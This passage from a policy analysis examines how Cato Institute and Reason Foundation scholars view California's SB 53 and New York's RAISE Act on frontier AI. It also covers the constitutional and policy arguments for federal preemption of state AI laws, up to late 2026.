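The primer comes close to criticizing SB 53 when it discusses whistleblowers. It prefers the draft's protections because they are narrower than "similar proposals at the state level" and so make it harder for disgruntled employees to avoid dismissal by making an accusation. The primer doesn't name those proposals, though California's law is an obvious candidate.

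The draft would also preempt state rules on AI development for three years, and Cato's scholars treat preemption as essential, so none of this means they accept the state laws. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) welcomed the draft "regardless of its specifics" as a sign that Congress recognized a state patchwork was the wrong approach. In October, Londoño wrote that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it was a single statute that overrode state laws.

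### The Reason Foundation's verdicts

The Reason Foundation, another libertarian think tank, did review both measures. It liked California's law and disliked New York's bill. The foundation also publishes the magazine where Huddleston's 2024 essay appeared.

In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the foundation called SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. It approved of the law's reliance on disclosure and incident reports, which leave companies free to experiment and give legislators information for writing better rules later. It also suggested, as Cato's scholars have not, that SB 53 could serve as a model for other states until a federal law exists.

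The foundation had doubts as well. It noted that the efficiency of AI training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in four years, well below the law's threshold. The foundation also feared that the summaries companies must file every three months, even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the state analyzed them properly. Frazier's worry about accountability theatre is similar.

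The foundation's commentary *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* is about the bill that passed in June 2025. It mainly objected that legislators had banned releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" without giving examples or probability thresholds. This left the attorney general to decide what the phrase meant, with little further say for the legislature or the public.

The commentary misstates the bill's casualty threshold as 100 million people instead of 100, and its fines as $5 million to $15 million, half the actual maximums. It also overstates the attorney general's power. The attorney general could have chosen which companies to sue, but a judge would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, which is why Frazier worried about judges' training.

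The amendments removed the ban on unreasonable risk, which was the foundation's main example. But the new office can write its own regulations, so the foundation's concern about executive power also applies to the amended law, in some ways more directly than it did to the bill.

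## Why do Cato scholars say states should not regulate frontier models?

Cato reviewed a federal version of SB 53's main duties fairly favorably, so its objection to the state laws is largely about who should make the rules. Jennifer Huddleston's arguments are mainly about policy. She says that AI development crosses state lines, that one state's rule can end up applying to everyone, and that existing law already covers most harms. Kevin Frazier makes a constitutional argument, though he wrote nearly all of it before joining Cato.

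### Huddleston on interstate technology

Cato's fullest policy argument is in a blog post published between November 19, 2025, when a draft executive order on state AI laws became public, and December 11, when President Donald Trump signed the final version. Huddleston almost certainly wrote it, since its author mentions discussing the subject in June, when Huddleston published a Cato post defending a moratorium (a temporary federal ban on state AI laws). The later post is probably *Preemption or Patchwork*, which Huddleston linked to the following year. Newsom had already signed SB 53 and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE bill, but the post mentions neither.

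By Huddleston's count, states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills and enacted more than 160 laws. As in the 2024 essay, Huddleston warned that smaller companies would struggle to bear compliance costs, but added that even laws friendly to companies could impose them. Some states offer sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules, but a company might need separate approval in all 50 states unless they recognized one another's decisions.

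Huddleston called state rules on AI models "particularly problematic" because lawmakers would be setting requirements for a technology that is still changing quickly, and because a company might withhold a product from the whole country to avoid breaking one state's law. Any state, not just California, could therefore cause the Sacramento Effect.

The post uses Colorado's AI act as its example, which is an odd choice because SB 53 is a much clearer case of model-level regulation. Colorado's act put duties on developers as well as users, but it mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The omission of SB 53 is more surprising because the draft order, which Huddleston discussed at length, apparently cited both laws, according to *Federal Preemption in AI Governance* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2025).

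According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, the Justice Department has since intervened in court against Colorado's act, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement entirely. By June 2026, lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement.

Huddleston had made a similar case to the Justice Department on September 12, 2025, in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*. The comments cite California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and a New York bill other than RAISE. Their cost figures are for data privacy laws. California estimated that initial compliance with its law could cost more than $55 billion, and a think tank projected that the patchwork of state laws would cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032.

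Those numbers are weak evidence about frontier AI laws. A small business with a website may have to comply with several states' privacy laws, while SB 53's main duties apply only to very large developers. Huddleston acknowledged that the patchwork was most detailed and quantifiable in privacy.

Huddleston argued that general laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to people who use AI, and that lawmakers should find out whether a problem is truly new before writing an AI law for it. This argument is convincing for voice-cloning scams but less so for the disasters that SB 53 addresses, which the post doesn't discuss. Criminal law can punish a terrorist after an attack, but it doesn't give officials the results of a developer's tests of whether its model can help with bioweapons.

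California's suit against OpenAI gives Huddleston's argument some support because it relies on general laws. But the state sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Reporting laws are meant to warn officials sooner, although SB 53 did not do so in that case.

Huddleston would still let states protect civil liberties when their own agencies use AI, restrict the use of data they collect, and make clear that using AI doesn't excuse anyone from existing law. The comments to the Justice Department also accepted state rules on government purchasing and police use of AI.

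Huddleston also had doubts about preempting state laws by executive order, because a later president could revoke the order and it would change little unless courts ruled against those laws. The draft order directed the Federal Trade Commission to determine which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI, and Huddleston worried that federal judgments about truth could themselves threaten free speech. The draft also tied federal broadband money to state AI policy, much as earlier bills had tried to do, and Huddleston objected to creating "legislation" this way under any administration.

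After Trump signed the order, another Cato post, also apparently by Huddleston, called it "a positive step" but repeated that it was less durable than a statute. Huddleston hoped the order might revive the Commerce Clause as a limit on state technology laws, a limit Frazier had already argued for.

### Frazier and the pork case

The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Courts have long held that it also limits the states, even when Congress has passed no law on a subject. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or, less often, that burden interstate trade too heavily.

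Frazier presented the constitutional argument to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* on September 18, 2025, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53 and more than four months before Cato announced Frazier's appointment. An article version, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, lists only Frazier's position at the University of Texas.

Frazier started with the founders, who gave up the Articles of Confederation partly because states kept interfering with one another's trade. In Frazier's reading, they made the federal government alone responsible for matters that affect the whole country's economic and political stability. Frazier put frontier AI in that category because it has made bioweapons easier to create. Frazier argued that states aren't entitled to step in just because Congress does nothing about such a danger.

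This last claim is hard to accept. States can usually pass public safety laws until Congress overrides them. Frazier's rule would also mean that the more dangerous a technology became, the less a state could do about it while Congress was deadlocked.

The rest of the argument is about state laws that affect people in other states. Frazier said that the size of California's economy and population gives it no more authority over people elsewhere than Delaware has. If a California law changes the AI model that Texans use, they can't vote out the legislators responsible.

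The main legal obstacle is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians buy almost all their pork from other states, so the law pressured farmers across the country to build bigger pens. The producers argued that a state couldn't control farming beyond its borders.

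The challengers lost, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large practical effects elsewhere. The law treated California farmers the same as everyone else, and the doctrine is mainly meant to stop states from favoring their own businesses. The justices disagreed about whether the burden on trade might still be too great, but a majority dismissed that claim too.

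Frazier thinks AI differs from pig farming because a developer can't divide a training run the way a farmer can divide a herd. "A pig is a pig," Frazier told the subcommittee, but a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from one trained to meet another's. Farmers can afford new pens, but training two frontier models could cost a billion dollars. A single training run can take months, and no company could afford 50 of them.

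The difference is real, but it may not be enough to win in court. The justices rejected the broader rule against effects in other states for reasons that didn't depend on whether farmers could divide their herds. A better precedent for Frazier is *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. Frazier and Adam Thierer cited the case in an article on the website of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. They argued that Iowa had treated each truck as something it could regulate separately, when the truck was part of a national transportation network. A state rule that forced a company to retrain its model might similarly interfere with national commerce.

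### Does this reach a duty to publish?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't tell companies how to train their models. A company can train one model, write one safety framework that covers both states' requirements, and publish it once. It has to send incident reports to two state offices with different deadlines, but people in Los Angeles, Albany and Houston can all use the same model. Frazier's comparison with pig pens therefore doesn't apply to the main duties in either law. Both laws are less intrusive in this respect than the pork law, which required farmers to change how they made their product.

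The laws can still affect a model indirectly. If a company's framework promises a particular safeguard, the company may have to build it into the model everyone uses, though the company chose to make that promise. New York's ban on operating without a current registration could keep a model out of the state, but the company could fix that by filing the form.

A bill that Frazier drafted might block SB 53 anyway. On September 23, 2025, *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) proposed a federal statute that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate how people use AI within their borders. To tell the two kinds of law apart, judges would consider whether a law required changes to a model's design, architecture or training. That factor would help SB 53 avoid suspension.

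However, the judges would also compare a law's effects on other states with its local benefits. Frazier's bill would also stop states from requiring safety testing for the development of advanced models. Since SB 53 makes large developers report on their risk assessments, a judge could well find that the bill preempted it. A state could ask for a federal waiver, but a law with a waiver would have to expire within 18 months unless the state renewed it with a new waiver, and no waiver could last beyond the three-year suspension.

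Frazier's bill therefore goes further than the constitutional argument behind it. Congress can override even state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would allow, so someone can reject Frazier's reading of the pork case and still think Congress should preempt SB 53.

In the same article, Frazier called SB 53's requirement for regular reviews of its definitions "a step in the right direction". In the House testimony, Frazier also wanted states to "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts". Frazier was discussing rules for the places where people use AI, not endorsing SB 53's duties on developers, but the testimony shows that Frazier doesn't object to every state disclosure rule.

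A duty to publish might be more vulnerable under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Frazier and Thierer argued in their R Street article that some state AI laws violate the amendment, but they didn't apply that argument to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Whether light rules add up

Frazier and Thierer did discuss both laws in the R Street article, which apparently dates from early 2026. Frazier's byline mentions the University of Texas and the Abundance Institute but not Cato. He and Thierer accepted that the two laws were "more moderate than their previous iterations", but still objected to New York and California setting national standards for AI companies outside their borders.

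That objection applies more to New York than to California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. A state normally has authority over companies within its borders.

Part of the case against even light state rules is technical. Frazier and Thierer argued that a small change in training could alter a model's answers for users everywhere, much as using salt instead of sugar ruins cookies. This is a reason to worry about a state that regulates training, but not about one that asks for a safety framework.

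The other part of the argument is that a rule that costs little in one state could become expensive if every state, or even every city, wrote its own version. In May 2025, Frazier and Thierer (2025) pointed out in *1,000 AI Bills* that states had introduced almost eight AI bills a day that year. Most such bills fail, however. Frazier and Thierer later counted more than 1,200 that legislatures considered in 2025 and a little over 180 that passed. Only three states had enacted frontier-model laws of this kind by October 2026.

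New York's copying of SB 53 also fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank study of laws and bills up to June 2026, found state proposals converging on a few shared measures. The strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice had become law. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, doubts that the remaining differences matter much to the companies involved. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he called the cost of complying with laws like SB 53 "a rounding error" for them.

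A company can usually handle rules that differ only in strictness by following the strictest one. It has a much bigger problem if one state requires what another forbids, but California's and New York's laws don't obviously conflict in that way. Illinois's audits and any rules from New York's new office could still make state requirements diverge.

Convergence can also support the case for a federal law. If states want much the same thing, Congress could require it once. Frazier and Thierer proposed roughly this, saying that Congress could "easily federalize those standards" through CAISI, the federal center that tests models. What should happen before Congress agrees on a standard is a harder question. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, the New York State Senate's reply to their 2025 article, accused them of exaggerating the costs of regulation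 and minimizing the costs of having none.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doubts that Congress can settle the division of power between the federal government and the states all at once. In a November 2025 LawAI article, Bullock compared deciding it in advance to furnishing an office building before anyone has drawn the blueprints. Bullock doesn't think preemption always needs new federal rules to replace the state ones. In 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airline prices and routes while also cutting its own regulation, because it had concluded that competition would serve passengers better, but by then it had decades of experience with airlines.

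Huddleston's late-2025 post has better examples of acting early. In the 1990s, while the internet was still new, Congress limited state taxes on internet access and, through Section 230, protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. But each law dealt with a fairly specific problem, and a ban on all state regulation of AI development would be much broader.

### Preemption in December 2026

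Congress has not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress then left a similar ban out of the annual defense bill, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

Trump's December 2025 order then instructed two White House officials to propose a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to LawAI. LawAI found the signed order very similar in substance to the leaked draft. Crowell & Moring explained in *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* that the draft would not have had the force of law and depended on federal agencies to carry it out.

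In March 2026 the White House released a framework that urged Congress to preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". Frazier had not testified to the House as a Cato scholar, but he was a Cato fellow by the time he endorsed the framework in a Cato Institute news release. He warned that the country's hopes for AI would "drown in red tape" if states kept regulating out of fear. His one-paragraph statement doesn't mention SB 53, the RAISE Act or the pork case.

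The Great American AI Act, the June draft that Cato reviewed, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably cover both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Huddleston, who welcomed the draft, wrote that neither a patchwork of state laws nor a series of "impermanent" executive orders was the right approach.

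The draft met opposition from both supporters and critics of AI regulation. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption.

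A later proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would preempt state law more narrowly. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but mostly let states regulate how AI is deployed and used.

In Cato's most recent comment on the federal debate, on November 13, Londoño wrote that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed AI regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers a light touch. Londoño saw this as an opening for a modest law. But if Congress and the president can't agree on a bill, the state laws will stay in force.

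The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption on a panel in early December.
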